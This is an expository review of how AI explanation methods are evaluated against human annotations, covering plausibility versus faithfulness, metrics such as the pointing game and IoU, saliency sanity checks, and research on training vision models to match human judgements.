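# Judging AI explanations against human expectations

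## What it means to grade an explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. It developed alongside deep neural networks, whose outputs depend on millions of learned numbers that nobody can read as reasons. Researchers have built hundreds of explanation methods. Some colour the parts of a photograph that mattered, some highlight words in a document, and some produce a paragraph of prose. Two methods applied to the same output of the same model can give conflicting explanations, so researchers need a way to judge them. A common approach is to ask people what the explanation should look like and measure how close each method comes. This conflates whether an explanation convinces people with whether it is true of the model.

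*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviews how researchers test these methods and sets out a notation that separates the parts. A model, *f*, is a program that has learned from examples to turn an input *x*, such as a photograph, into an output *f(x)*, such as the label "dog". An explainer, *e*, is a method that takes the model and an input and produces an explanation of the output. For photographs, the explanation is often a heat map, an overlay marking the regions that supposedly mattered. The model and explainer are usually separate pieces of software, and one can fail while the other works. The third part is the human reference, which is the box, highlighted words or expected steps that people supply and that a benchmark treats as the correct explanation.

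Of the 312 papers in that review that introduced a new explainer between 2014 and 2020, about a third supported it only with examples that looked right. Another 181 ran at least one quantitative test, and 68 of those measured agreement with what people expected, the most common criterion. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) cites a study of 25 machine-learning practitioners in which 32 percent also chose an explainer by this criterion.

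### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. The terms are older, but the field usually draws the distinction as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) did in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Work as recent as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still starts from it.

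An explanation can sound plausible without reflecting the model's actual reasoning, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose engineers attach a text generator to a classifier and train the generator on explanations that people wrote. Its sentences will sound like human reasons, but nothing ensures that they reflect what the classifier computed. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but false explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, worse than an obviously poor one, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

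Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the judge, or a panel of experts, cannot simply rate faithfulness as well, because if people already knew how the model reached its output, they would not need the explanation. Reference answers from annotators have the same problem, since they record what people think the model *should* have used.

Checking whether people perform better with an explanation doesn't show whether the explanation is accurate either. The same paper describes a hypothetical explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and reject the silly ones, so they make better decisions. A study of user performance would rate these explanations highly because they warn users of the model's errors, even though none of them accurately describes how the model works.

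### How agreement becomes a score

Any score of this kind compares the explainer's output *e(f, x)* with a human reference *h(x, y)*, where *y* is the correct label. Only the explainer's output depends on the model *f*. For example, an annotator who knows that a photograph shows a dog draws a box around the dog, perhaps years before anyone trains the model under test. The box would be the same if that model worked on entirely different principles. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, make the reference's independence from the model their central criticism of all such measures.

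Four measures recur:

- Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area that explainer and reference share by the area that either one covers. If the explainer marks 40 pixels, the annotator marks 60, and 20 are common to both, the IoU is 20/80, or 0.25.
- Hit rate, also known as the pointing game, is the share of images in which the explainer's highest-scoring point falls inside the reference. With 83 hits in 100 images it is 83 percent.
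- Token F1 applies to words and averages precision and recall (their harmonic mean). If the explainer marks five words, the annotator four, and they share three, precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4 and F1 is 0.67.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no cut-off. It is the chance that a random item inside the reference gets a higher importance score than a random item outside it. Two reference words scoring 0.9 and 0.4, against three other words scoring 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, win five of the six pairings, which gives 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5.

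These measures can disagree with each other, so "agreement with people" refers to several quantities even before we consider the model. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, reports a correlation of 0.78 between token F1 and an F1 score based on overlapping spans, but a correlation of 0.01 between the span score and AUPRC, which is similar to AUROC but uses precision and recall.

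The literature usually classifies these scores correctly as measures of plausibility, but then interprets them inconsistently. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, treats a low token F1 as a sign of less interpretable explanations. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) carefully defines plausibility as persuasiveness, whether or not the explanation is correct, but a few lines later describes annotators' highlights as possible "ground-truth explanations". The highlights may be ground truth about the text, but they contain no information about any model.

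### Three reasons for a low score

When an explanation differs from the reference, at least one of three things is true: the model reasons differently from people, the explainer has misdescribed the model, or the reference is wrong.

Wang and Wang built a case in which the model is responsible for the mismatch between an explanation and human expectations. They trained a linear classifier on images of handwritten digits. It multiplies each pixel's value by a learned weight and adds up the results. Each product is exactly what that pixel contributed to the score, so an explanation that lists the products is faithful by construction. They drew a box around each digit, and the most important pixel fell inside it every time, a hit rate of 100 percent. Then they altered the weights on the top left pixel so that it made the largest contribution to every digit's score. This added the same amount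 to all ten scores, so the highest-scoring digit didn't change and accuracy stayed at 79.51 percent, but the hit rate fell to zero.

The explanation was true both times. But the corner pixel never helps to tell a 7 from a 1, so a reader could reasonably want it left out of an explanation of the *choice* between them. That objection doesn't apply to a more ordinary case in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), where a classifier can recognise cars by the bodywork or by the highway behind them. If it uses the highway, a faithful heat map highlights the road and gets a low score when compared with a box drawn around the car.

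The same map of the road could also come from a classifier that relies on bodywork and a faulty explainer. Inspecting the map more closely will not distinguish the two cases. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 papers on evaluating explanations, lays out the combinations of sound and faulty models with sound and faulty explainers. A person who judges by the map's appearance reaches the right conclusion in only one of them. A reassuring map may even come from a model that uses the background and a faulty explainer that marks the object anyway.

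The reference can also be at fault, because annotators miss evidence or because several different explanations would do. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticises the usual practice of comparing against a single human explanation on tasks where people could validly give several. For *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), four annotators marked the relevant passages in samples from a range of language tasks. Their agreement was good on one set of school science questions, moderate on two other datasets and generally low on the rest. These figures are rough because only three samples per dataset went to all four annotators, but according to the paper, earlier work with similar instructions found the same. A low score for an explainer is therefore weak evidence of a bad explanation on tasks where two careful annotators would also score poorly against each other.

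Grading explanations against human expectations rests on the assumption that a model with accurate predictions must be using the intended evidence. DFKI, the German AI research centre behind the VXAI framework, states this assumption explicitly in its online catalogue of measures. It often holds, because the model learned from data that people labelled, and a competent model will therefore often rely on the same evidence they do. It fails when a model reaches correct answers in a way its overseers would not have, and the model's accuracy does not reveal the failure.

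### Two selection effects

Benchmarks exist to choose between things, so the practical harm lies in what a score selects. An invented example isolates it. Models A and B classify the same 100 photographs with equal accuracy. A uses the object. B uses some other cue that lies outside the annotators' box and is, by stipulation, just as reliable. Explainer F marks whatever the model really used. Explainer P marks the object every time, whatever the model did. The hit rates are:

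| | Explainer F (faithful) | Explainer P (always marks the object) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (uses the object) | 100 | 100 |
| Model B (uses a cue outside the box) | 0 | 100 |
| Average for the explainer | 50 | 100 |

A researcher who ranks explainers by average hit rate picks P, which contains no information about either model, over F, which is right about both. This is the explainer-selection effect, in which methods score higher if they show people what they expect. A researcher who trusts F and uses it to rank models picks A over B, though the two are equally accurate. This is the model-selection effect, in which models score higher if they reason as people do. A researcher using P could not tell the models apart and would learn nothing about B's unusual cue.

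There is no reason to choose P if the purpose is to find out what a model did. Choosing A may be sensible, because outside invented examples we can't simply assume that B's cue is reliable. The cue may be a shortcut, which predicts the label in the data at hand but fails when conditions change. For example, a model that relies on the highway to recognize a car could miss a car in a field. Preferring familiar evidence helps guard against such failures. The hit rate can't show whether this precaution was needed, because B scores zero whether or not its cue is reliable.

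Jin and colleagues draw a similar distinction in how engineers use plausibility during training. If engineers hold the explainer fixed and train the model until its explanations look plausible, the model may learn better features and make fewer mistakes, but the explainer does not improve. If they hold the model fixed and choose or tune the explainer for plausibility, they raise the plausibility scores for wrong predictions as well as right ones. This produces more of what the paper calls misleading explanations, which give convincing reasons for wrong answers.

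They checked this on 16 explainers applied to neural networks that grade brain tumours from MRI scans, with 370 test cases. Explainers with higher average plausibility also produced a larger share of misleading explanations, with a high rank correlation. Part of this correlation follows from the definition of "misleading", which includes high plausibility. But that is also the mechanism they have in mind, because the plausibility score includes no penalty for a wrong prediction. The explainers also differed in how truthful they were. The same tendency appeared among the five most truthful, but five was too few to test.

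### Why not score faithfulness instead?

*ICE* (2026), a paper on testing explanations by intervention, found almost no correlation between plausibility and faithfulness on e-SNLI, a dataset in which people marked the words that justify an inference from one sentence to another. It measured plausibility as each explanation's IoU with the human-marked words, and faithfulness by altering the input and observing the model. Across language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the correlation never exceeded 0.04 in absolute value. With about 400 examples per model, the test would probably have detected a correlation of 0.14 or more. A weak link therefore remains possible, but plausibility seems unlikely to be a useful substitute for faithfulness, at least on this dataset.

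The same paper shows why people keep using the human reference anyway. For one model on e-SNLI, the faithfulness score was 86.4 percent when the test deleted words and 42.6 percent when it filled the gaps with retrieved text. The first score would count as faithful and the second as worse than no explanation. Other ways of altering the input have similar problems. Wang and Wang examined a popular test that blanks out the pixels an explainer ranks highest and measures how quickly the model's confidence drops. At first, blanking random pixels lowered confidence faster than blanking those ranked highest by a well-known explainer, apparently because scattered holes make an image unlike anything the model has seen. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about measuring faithfulness, concludes that the available proxies rest on different assumptions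 and can disagree, and calls validation an open problem.

Comparing an explanation with a box drawn around a dog cannot show that the explanation is wrong about the model, though the box is at least a stable standard. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* requires that a check on an explanation be capable of refuting it. Even a crude intervention can do that, because it tests the model itself. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explainer to pass every such check, since any explanation simplifies and so loses something, and they ask for grades of faithfulness instead of a pass or fail.

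### The dispute over plausibility as a goal

Many researchers accept all of this and still want explanations to be plausible. Dembinsky and colleagues list seven things an explanation should achieve, including agreement with human expectations and fidelity to the model's true reasoning. Their framework counts some measures towards both, including comparison with annotated or synthetic data, the measure associated with the most papers. Nauta and colleagues similarly list twelve properties, including "coherence" with prior knowledge and "correctness". *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that an explanation has to be plausible to be intelligible, and intelligible to be useful. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) goes furthest, calling plausibility the most fundamental property of a valid explanation and necessary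 for every purpose.

*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) argues on more practical grounds that most users cannot use exhaustive algorithmic detail, and that an explanation that draws on familiar patterns of reasoning may serve them better even if it omits some of that detail. The experts interviewed for the paper were less comfortable with this in medicine, where one thought a false explanation might do more damage.

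*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) favors explanations that are both plausible and faithful, but warns that a plausible, unfaithful one may deceive its user. Jacovi and Goldberg, who drew the original distinction between the two properties, go further in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). They observe that persuasion is a goal of whoever gives an explanation, while the person receiving it wants to understand the decision, even when it is wrong. A system tuned for plausibility therefore works against its user when the decision is wrong and the user most needs help. They conclude that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue.

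Jin and colleagues examine six arguments for the criterion: that plausible explanations are easier to understand, make the system more transparent, earn trust, match the way people judge each other's explanations, show that the model has learned human-like features, and signal a correct prediction. Their response to the trust argument has the most evidence behind it. Thirty-five neurosurgeons each graded 25 brain scans with AI help. On average, they rated the AI's heat map 6.45 out of 10 when their final grade matched the AI's, and 3.82 when it did not. Some doctors who agreed with the AI would have reached the same grade alone, so agreement is only a rough sign of persuasion. But the gap is large, and plausibility still had an effect on agreement after an adjustment for how easy each scan was.

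When an AI is sometimes wrong, the effect of persuasion depends on which of its suggestions people accept. Suppose a doctor either takes the AI's answer or keeps their own. The paper proves that if explanations look equally convincing for right and wrong answers, the team can't be more accurate than the better of the two. For example, if the AI is right 90 percent of the time and the doctor 80 percent, the team's accuracy is a weighted average of those figures, which is 85 percent if the doctor accepts half the time and never above 90. Now suppose the explanations look worse when the AI is wrong, so that the doctor accepts 95 percent of its correct answers and 30 percent of its mistakes. If the doctor is still right on 80 percent of the remaining cases, the team reaches 94.7 percent. These percentages are invented, but the limit is general. Jin and colleagues would therefore keep plausibility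 as a means to an end, useful to the extent that it tracks whether the prediction is correct. For the 16 tumour explainers, the correlation between plausibility and correctness was only about 0.3 to 0.4.

This remedy creates a problem for anyone overseeing a model whose reasoning is correct but unfamiliar. If doctors learn to treat a strange explanation as a sign of a mistake, they will also reject strange explanations of correct answers. Wang and Wang think implausible explanations are the really useful ones, because they may reveal what people did not know about the model.

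Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "plausible." *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* calls an explanation plausible if it makes sense to its user. Comparing an explanation with a box or a set of highlighted words tests the narrower question of whether it is the one the user would have given. Under the rating instructions in *Disagreeing Rationales*, annotators answer both questions with a single score from 1 to 5.

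An example from Jin and colleagues shows the difference between the two meanings. A model labels a photograph "bee", and the heat map covers the flowers. On its own the map is baffling. With a caption saying that the highlighted region is flowers, anyone can follow how the model got its answer and see that flowers are a poor reason for it. The explanation is now easy to understand, but it is still nothing like what a person would have offered. The argument that users must understand explanations is therefore sound, but it supports plausibility only in the wider meaning, while an overlap score measures the narrower one.

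Human expectations are a legitimate standard for the *form* of an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg studied systems in which one component selects words from a text and a second predicts the label from those words alone. The highlighted words are faithful in the sense that the predictor received no other input. But the selector can encode the answer in its choice of highlights, for instance by highlighting early words for one label and late words for another, and a reader who looks to the words themselves for evidence will misread them. To test whether such a code was possible, they trained a separate classifier on the *positions* of the highlights, with the words removed. On film reviews, where guessing gives 50 percent, it recovered the label 69 percent of the time for one system and 54 percent for another. The positions therefore carried information about the label, though this doesn't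 prove that the predictors used it.

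## Boxes drawn around objects in photographs

Heat maps are easiest to grade against human expectations on photographs, because several large image collections already have their objects marked. ImageNet holds more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, many with boxes around the named objects. PASCAL VOC and COCO, two collections of everyday scenes, have boxes and outlines. Researchers used these marks to compare explainers and later to rank models. Some now train models to use the same parts of an image that people look at.

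### The pointing game

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game, which produces the hit rate described earlier, to compare heat maps for image classifiers. The full procedure is:

1. Take a trained classifier and a photograph that contains, say, a dog and a sofa.
2. Give the explainer the correct label, "dog", whether or not the classifier would have predicted it.
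3. Find the highest point on the resulting heat map.
4. Count a hit if that point falls on any annotated dog, or within 15 pixels of one. Otherwise count a miss.
5. Divide hits by hits plus misses for each category, then average over the categories.

The 15-pixel margin accommodates one explainer whose maps are only seven pixels across at their narrowest. The test uses the correct label instead of the classifier's own answer, so a network that mistook the dog for a cat could still get a hit. Zhang and colleagues were open about this. They wanted to locate objects using classifiers that had never learned locations, and the annotated object is the right answer for that purpose. But the score can mislead a reader who takes it as a measure of how well the map explains the classifier.

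The reported results also include a baseline that always points at the centre of the image. The "difficult" columns below cover images where the object fills less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other category is present. GoogleNet and CNN-S are classifiers of the period.

| Hit rate, percent | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
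| Layer-wise relevance propagation, CNN-S | 68.1 | 41.3 | 32.5 | 24.0 |
| Plain gradient, GoogleNet | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop, GoogleNet | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

On VOC, a dot in the middle of the picture scores 69.5 percent, because photographers tend to centre their subjects. One published explainer scored slightly lower, but that does not make the dot a better explanation of the network. The best result, 85.1 percent, is only about halfway between the dot's score and a perfect one.

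COCO's crowded scenes lower the centre baseline to 27.7 percent, which makes the test harder, but a method that always marks the object, like explainer P in the earlier example, would still get a perfect score. Beating the baseline is evidence that a heat map depends on the photograph or the label, but not that it depends on the classifier.

The ranking of explainers also depends on the kind of agreement a benchmark measures. Excitation backprop, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, traces a label's score back through the network's positive connections. Its contrastive version subtracts the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant", which leaves only the most distinctive parts. A map of only the trunk can point to the elephant without showing the animal's full extent. The contrastive version beat the plain one throughout the pointing game but did worse when the task was to draw a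 box that overlaps the main object's box by at least half. It failed on 57.0 percent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 38.7 percent for the plain version.

Zhang and colleagues show two typical failures, one of which is a map for "sink" that peaks on the faucet. They explain that faucets and sinks often appear together, so the network's attention "falsely focuses" on the faucet. But if the network had learned to recognise sinks by their faucets, the map was correct and showed how the network identifies sinks. Elsewhere in the paper, a map for "father" lands mostly on a child, and they take this as a clue to what the classifier has learned. They should have read the faucet map the same way, or at least tested it by painting out the faucet and checking whether the score for "sink" fell.

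### Heat maps that barely depend on the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether popular heat maps depend on the model at all. They took a network trained on ImageNet and replaced its learned weights with random numbers, block by block from the output end down, until nothing learned remained. After each of 17 stages, they recomputed the heat map for the same photograph. A map that explains what the network had learned should degrade as the learned weights disappear.

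In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels. It got more than 95 percent of them right by memorising them, but it could only guess on new images. They compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

The plain gradient measures how much the label's score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Its maps differed substantially in both tests, as did those from GradCAM, a coarser method that works from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop also computes a gradient, discarding negative values on the way back through the network, but its maps stayed nearly the same as the weights became random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies a GradCAM map by a Guided Backprop map, had the same fault. With shuffled labels, the Guided Backprop maps changed visibly but still marked most of the digit as relevant, and a casual viewer would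 have found them reasonable.

Integrated gradients, another popular explainer, gave a more confusing result. In its map of a small bird, the bird's shape remained visible after several blocks of the network had been randomised. The ranking of pixels by importance also remained similar when signs were ignored. When signs were included, so that evidence for the label counted differently from evidence against it, the correlation with the original ranking dropped to zero almost as soon as randomisation began. Only the bird's shape survived, because this explainer in effect multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, and a picture of a bird multiplied by random numbers still looks like a bird.

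Adebayo and colleagues also compared the heat maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that highlights sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. Some were strikingly similar. The researchers explained this similarity for a network with a single convolutional layer, where the gradient at a pixel depends on which filter units around it are active. The same units are active throughout a uniform patch of sky, so the gradient there is constant. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, and so does the gradient. Even a random filter therefore produces outlines. The researchers suggest, but do not prove, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

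A map that traces edges will often put much of its weight on the object, because objects have outlines. It can therefore score well when graded by boxes, and look right to a person. The randomisation test needs no human reference and catches edge-tracing maps that grading by boxes can miss.

Passing this test proves less than researchers sometimes assume. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a set of patches. The heat maps changed a great deal when the weights did, and the paper takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". But a map can change with the weights and still misrepresent the model, so the test can rule out explainers that are insensitive to the model but can't show that the others are correct.

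### From grading explainers to ranking models

In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2024) used agreement with the human reference to evaluate the model rather than the explainer. They held the explainer fixed, averaged its agreement over a whole dataset, and reported the result alongside the model's accuracy. They measured agreement with both IoU and the pointing game's hit rate.

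The first experiment added a small coloured square to the corner of images of handwritten digits. In one version of the data each digit had its own colour, which a network could use as a shortcut, and in the other the colours were random. A network trained on the matching colours got 99.6 percent of similar test images right, against 98.1 percent for a network trained on random colours, so accuracy did not reveal the shortcut. The hit rate did reveal it, since the most important point fell on the digit in 69.9 percent of images for the network trained on random colours and in only 4.8 percent for the one trained on matching colours.

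Bang and colleagues found the same with photographs of celebrities. They selected training images in which black hair almost always went with smiling and blond hair with not smiling. A network trained on these images to detect smiles scored 93.6 percent on test images with a similar skew and 66.2 percent on balanced ones. Its most important point never fell on the mouth, compared with 26.3 percent of the time for a network trained on balanced images.

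That 26.3 percent is worth a second look, since it belongs to the *good* model. Cheeks and eyes also change when people smile, and the network apparently used them. Bang and colleagues went on to train three more networks on balanced data and scored each against several parts of the face:

| Smile detector | Accuracy | Top point on mouth | Top point on nose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 84.0% | 2.0% |
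| B | 92% | 0.2% | 54.3% |
| C | 93% | 39.0% | 29.8% |

Grading these models against the mouth alone would rank B level with the network that had learned hair colour. Yet B is about as accurate as A and learned from data in which hair colour was no help. Bang and colleagues point out that a model like B might be preferable where people wear masks. Their method can detect that a model departs from the reference without anyone guessing the shortcut beforehand, but it can't distinguish a shortcut from a sound cue that the reference leaves out unless someone has annotated that cue as well.

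When the researchers gave the network digit images with random colours, its accuracy fell from 99.6 to 46.1 percent, which showed that it had relied on colour. A low hit rate is a good reason to run such a test.

Bang and colleagues then scored 195 ImageNet classifiers against the collection's boxes and found that the score also depends on the explainer and the type of network. Average IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with the plain gradient and from 0.1 to 0.6 with GradCAM. Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks under the plain gradient, partly because the gradient comes out in rectangular blocks on networks that cut images into patches. A ranking that mixed the two kinds of network would therefore partly reflect artefacts of the explainer. However, IoU and hit rate put the models in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

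Agreement was low for some accurate models and high for some inaccurate ones. Bang and colleagues suggest that a model can rely on a shortcut inside the box. A model that identifies apples by their redness will have a heat map on the apple but will fail on a green one. Contrary to their expectation, they also found no correlation between agreement and how well a model adapted to a new task, which they tested by giving each model one example per category from CIFAR-100, a collection of small images.

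### Training models to match human importance maps

Engineers can use a box as a training target as well as to rank models. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) trained models on human importance maps, which are finer than boxes. The maps came from an online game, ClickMe, in which players reveal the parts of a photograph that they think matter while a neural network tries to name the object. Each map shows the share of players who clicked on each pixel, and the game had produced maps for 196,499 ImageNet photographs.

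They began by measuring 84 existing networks. For each photograph, they computed the rank correlation between the network's gradient map and the human map, then divided it by the correlation between two groups of people (0.66), so 100 percent means agreement as good as that between the two groups. The network with the highest agreement reached 38 percent. Among networks more accurate than that one, agreement fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate network, at 85.8 percent on ImageNet, had 22 percent agreement, the same as a network with 63 percent accuracy.

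Fel and colleagues used a version of the centre baseline. They averaged all the human maps into a single blob, heaviest in the middle, and compared it with each individual human map. Only 42 of the 84 networks agreed with people better than the blob did.

To raise agreement, they added a penalty to the training objective, which they call the neural harmonizer:

$$
\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \sum_i \left\lVert z(P_i(g))^+ - z(P_i(\varphi))^+ \right\rVert_2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2
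$$

Here *g* is the network's gradient map for a photograph and *φ* is the human map. *P<sub>i</sub>* shrinks a map to the *i*-th of several resolutions, so the two maps are compared in broad layout as well as in detail. The function *z* rescales each map to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the plus sign keeps only the above-average regions. The first term grows when the regions important to the network differ from those important to people. The second is the usual penalty for wrong labels, and the third discourages large weights. The λs set the balance between the terms. Photographs without a human map add nothing to the first term.

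For a vision transformer, agreement rose from 28.7 to 72.6 percent, and accuracy on ImageNet improved by 4 percent with no change to the network's design. Two convolutional networks also improved on both measures, while a third improved a lot in agreement but hardly at all in accuracy.

Fel and colleagues trained the network to match human maps under the same explainer they then used to score it, so part of the rise in agreement follows from the method. A network might match the maps by changing its gradients more than its reasoning. Their experiment with 199 people gives better evidence than the score. Participants had 550 milliseconds to decide whether a photograph contained an animal, with only some of the important pixels showing, and the networks were given the same partial images. As more of the object became visible, the harmonised transformer's accuracy followed the human pattern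 more closely than the ordinary transformer's did, although the training objective did not include this. Because the comparison uses the networks' answers rather than their heat maps, it suggests a real change in how the model works.

The change may not have been an improvement, because the penalty applies to every departure from the human map, and a departure may be a shortcut or a good cue that people don't use. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which explains the growing gap between accurate networks and people. They consider it equally likely that the networks have become better than people at the task or that the networks are exploiting quirks of ImageNet. The extra 4 percent is some evidence that human maps steered the transformer towards better features, but it was measured on ImageNet itself, where a shortcut would still work. Data on which the shortcut fails would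 make a better test.

### Agreement and accuracy on shifted data

In *VISFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) ran such a test on visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about an image, such as what colour a cat's eyes are. Earlier researchers had trained these models on the image regions that people consider relevant and reported higher accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues found that the gains persisted when random regions replaced the human ones, so the human annotations were very unlikely to be the cause.

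Ying and colleagues found that human-marked regions can help train a model to answer more accurately, even when the mix of question types changes. Their method trains the model to answer correctly from the marked regions alone, give low-confidence answers from the unmarked regions alone, assign no importance to unmarked regions, and produce heat maps that match the human marks. They tested it on ordinary data and on shifted data with a different mix of question types. On computer-generated scenes, accuracy on the shifted data rose from 36.8 to 43.8 percent, but fell to 33.3 percent when random regions replaced the human ones. Gains on two sets of real photographs were smaller, at about two to three points.

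Ying and colleagues studied 100 models and found that measuring how well a model's explanations matched human-marked regions did not help predict its accuracy on shifted data. Accuracy on ordinary data alone had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on shifted data. Adding measures of how plausible and how faithful each model's explanations were gave a correlation of 0.861. Other tests of whether a model was "right for the right reasons", such as its accuracy when it received only the human-marked regions, didn't help either. Adding the model's average confidence raised the correlation to 0.907, though this improvement didn't hold for a second type of model.

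On the computer-generated scenes, the paper's best method, training with all four objectives, produced the most accurate models on shifted data, but their heat maps agreed less with human regions than the untreated baseline's did (a score of 22.7 against 28.8). Training only to match heat maps produced the highest agreement, 37.2, but lower accuracy on shifted data, 41.6 percent. A developer who picked the model with the most human-looking explanations would have missed the one most accurate on shifted data.

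The results were different for individual predictions. Ying and colleagues sorted about four million of them by how faithful the explanation was, which they tested by removing or keeping the highlighted regions and measuring the model's confidence. Among the most faithful explanations, those that fully matched the human regions accompanied a correct answer about 90 percent of the time, compared with about 12.5 percent for those that matched least. Among the least faithful, agreement with the human regions was essentially unrelated to correctness. So an explanation that doesn't match the human regions is a warning sign only if someone has first established that it is faithful. It also depends on the task. If the question is about a cat's eyes, a model that isn't using the cat's eyes probably can't answer it reliably, but few problems tie the correct answer so closely to one region of the input.

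### The case for human-like vision

The best evidence for making vision models more human-like comes from a comparison without heat maps. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, started from a psychological task in which people see three pictures and choose the odd one out. A model can do the task too. It represents each picture as an activation, and the odd one out is the picture left over once the two with the most similar activations are paired.

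The researchers, several of them at Google DeepMind, had 4.7 million human choices covering 1,854 objects. They adjusted one large model to reproduce these choices, including how unsure people were. They used this model as a teacher to label ten million new triplets of ImageNet photographs, then fine-tuned other models on those labels. Before fine-tuning, one model's activations for lizards were close to those for some plants and fruits, which share lizards' colours, textures or backgrounds, but afterwards they were close to those for other animals.

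The treated models did better on several tests that had nothing to do with imitating people's choices:

- With only one labelled example per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset.
- On tests in which a category's members differ between training and testing, every type of model improved.
- On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to get wrong, accuracy rose for all models, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

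According to the paper, the gains in robustness are comparable to those from methods designed to improve it. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) tested nine of the treated models separately. The models predicted human odd-one-out choices 57.9 percent of the time, up from 48.0 percent before treatment. They also better predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects.

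An earlier survey of existing models, *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023), supports the same conclusion. It compared 491 vision models with over 425,000 human similarity judgements. The more human-like models did better on ImageNet-A and on sketches and paintings of familiar objects, even after a correction for ordinary accuracy. This result is stronger than any from the heat-map scores, because it suggests that a model's similarity to people helps predict its robustness even when its accuracy is already known.

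On learning from few examples, they found a U-shaped relationship: the most and the least human-like models both did better than those in the middle. They had predicted this from information theory. Suppose a teacher describes a new object to a student by answering questions of the form "is it closer to *a* than to *b*?", and the student's own sense of similarity differs from the teacher's on a fraction *ε* of such questions. Each answer then carries at most 1 − *H*(*ε*) bits of useful information, where

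$$
H(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)
$$

Each answer conveys about 0.53 bits at *ε* = 0.1 and none at *ε* = 0.5, where the answers might as well be coin flips. At *ε* = 0.9 it conveys 0.53 bits again, because a student who nearly always disagrees with the teacher can reverse every answer. The argument applies to models that differ from people in a consistent, invertible way, but not to models whose similarities are unrelated to ours. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that human-likeness is often sufficient for robustness and efficient learning but not necessary. A U-shape might also help explain why Bang and colleagues found no correlation with one-example learning, although they measured a different kind of agreement, based on where heat maps fell.

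The benefit does not extend to every kind of robustness. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, examined 118 models under deliberate attack, in which software makes small changes to an image to cause a mistake. Averaged over many measures, similarity to human and animal vision was only weakly linked to resistance to attack. A few measures predicted resistance well, especially those of whether a model responds to texture or shape. Resistance to attack also does not make a model categorise images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested 17 of the top-ranked resistant classifiers and found that they agreed with people on 61 to 73 percent of judgements. The highest agreement possible was about 86 to 88 percent, because people differ in their own judgements.

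Human-likeness scores can also rise for shallow reasons. The *Model-vs-human* benchmark compares models with people, partly by whether they make mistakes on the same images. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) set a record on it by blurring the images before the model received them, which halved the remaining gap to human observers. Blurring removes fine detail that networks use and people mostly don't. This may well be useful, but the model learned nothing new, so it didn't acquire human concepts.

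The results that do favour human-likeness come from photographs and drawings that people recognise easily, sorted into categories that people invented. "Animal" is a human concept, so a model whose activations group lizards with other animals has an advantage when the test is to find animals. ImageNet-A favours human-likeness even more, because it consists of images on which people do better than models. These results don't show whether becoming more human-like would help a model on a problem where people do badly. Muttenthaler and colleagues themselves note that human judgement contains flaws and contradictions, and that perfect alignment with it may not always be desirable.

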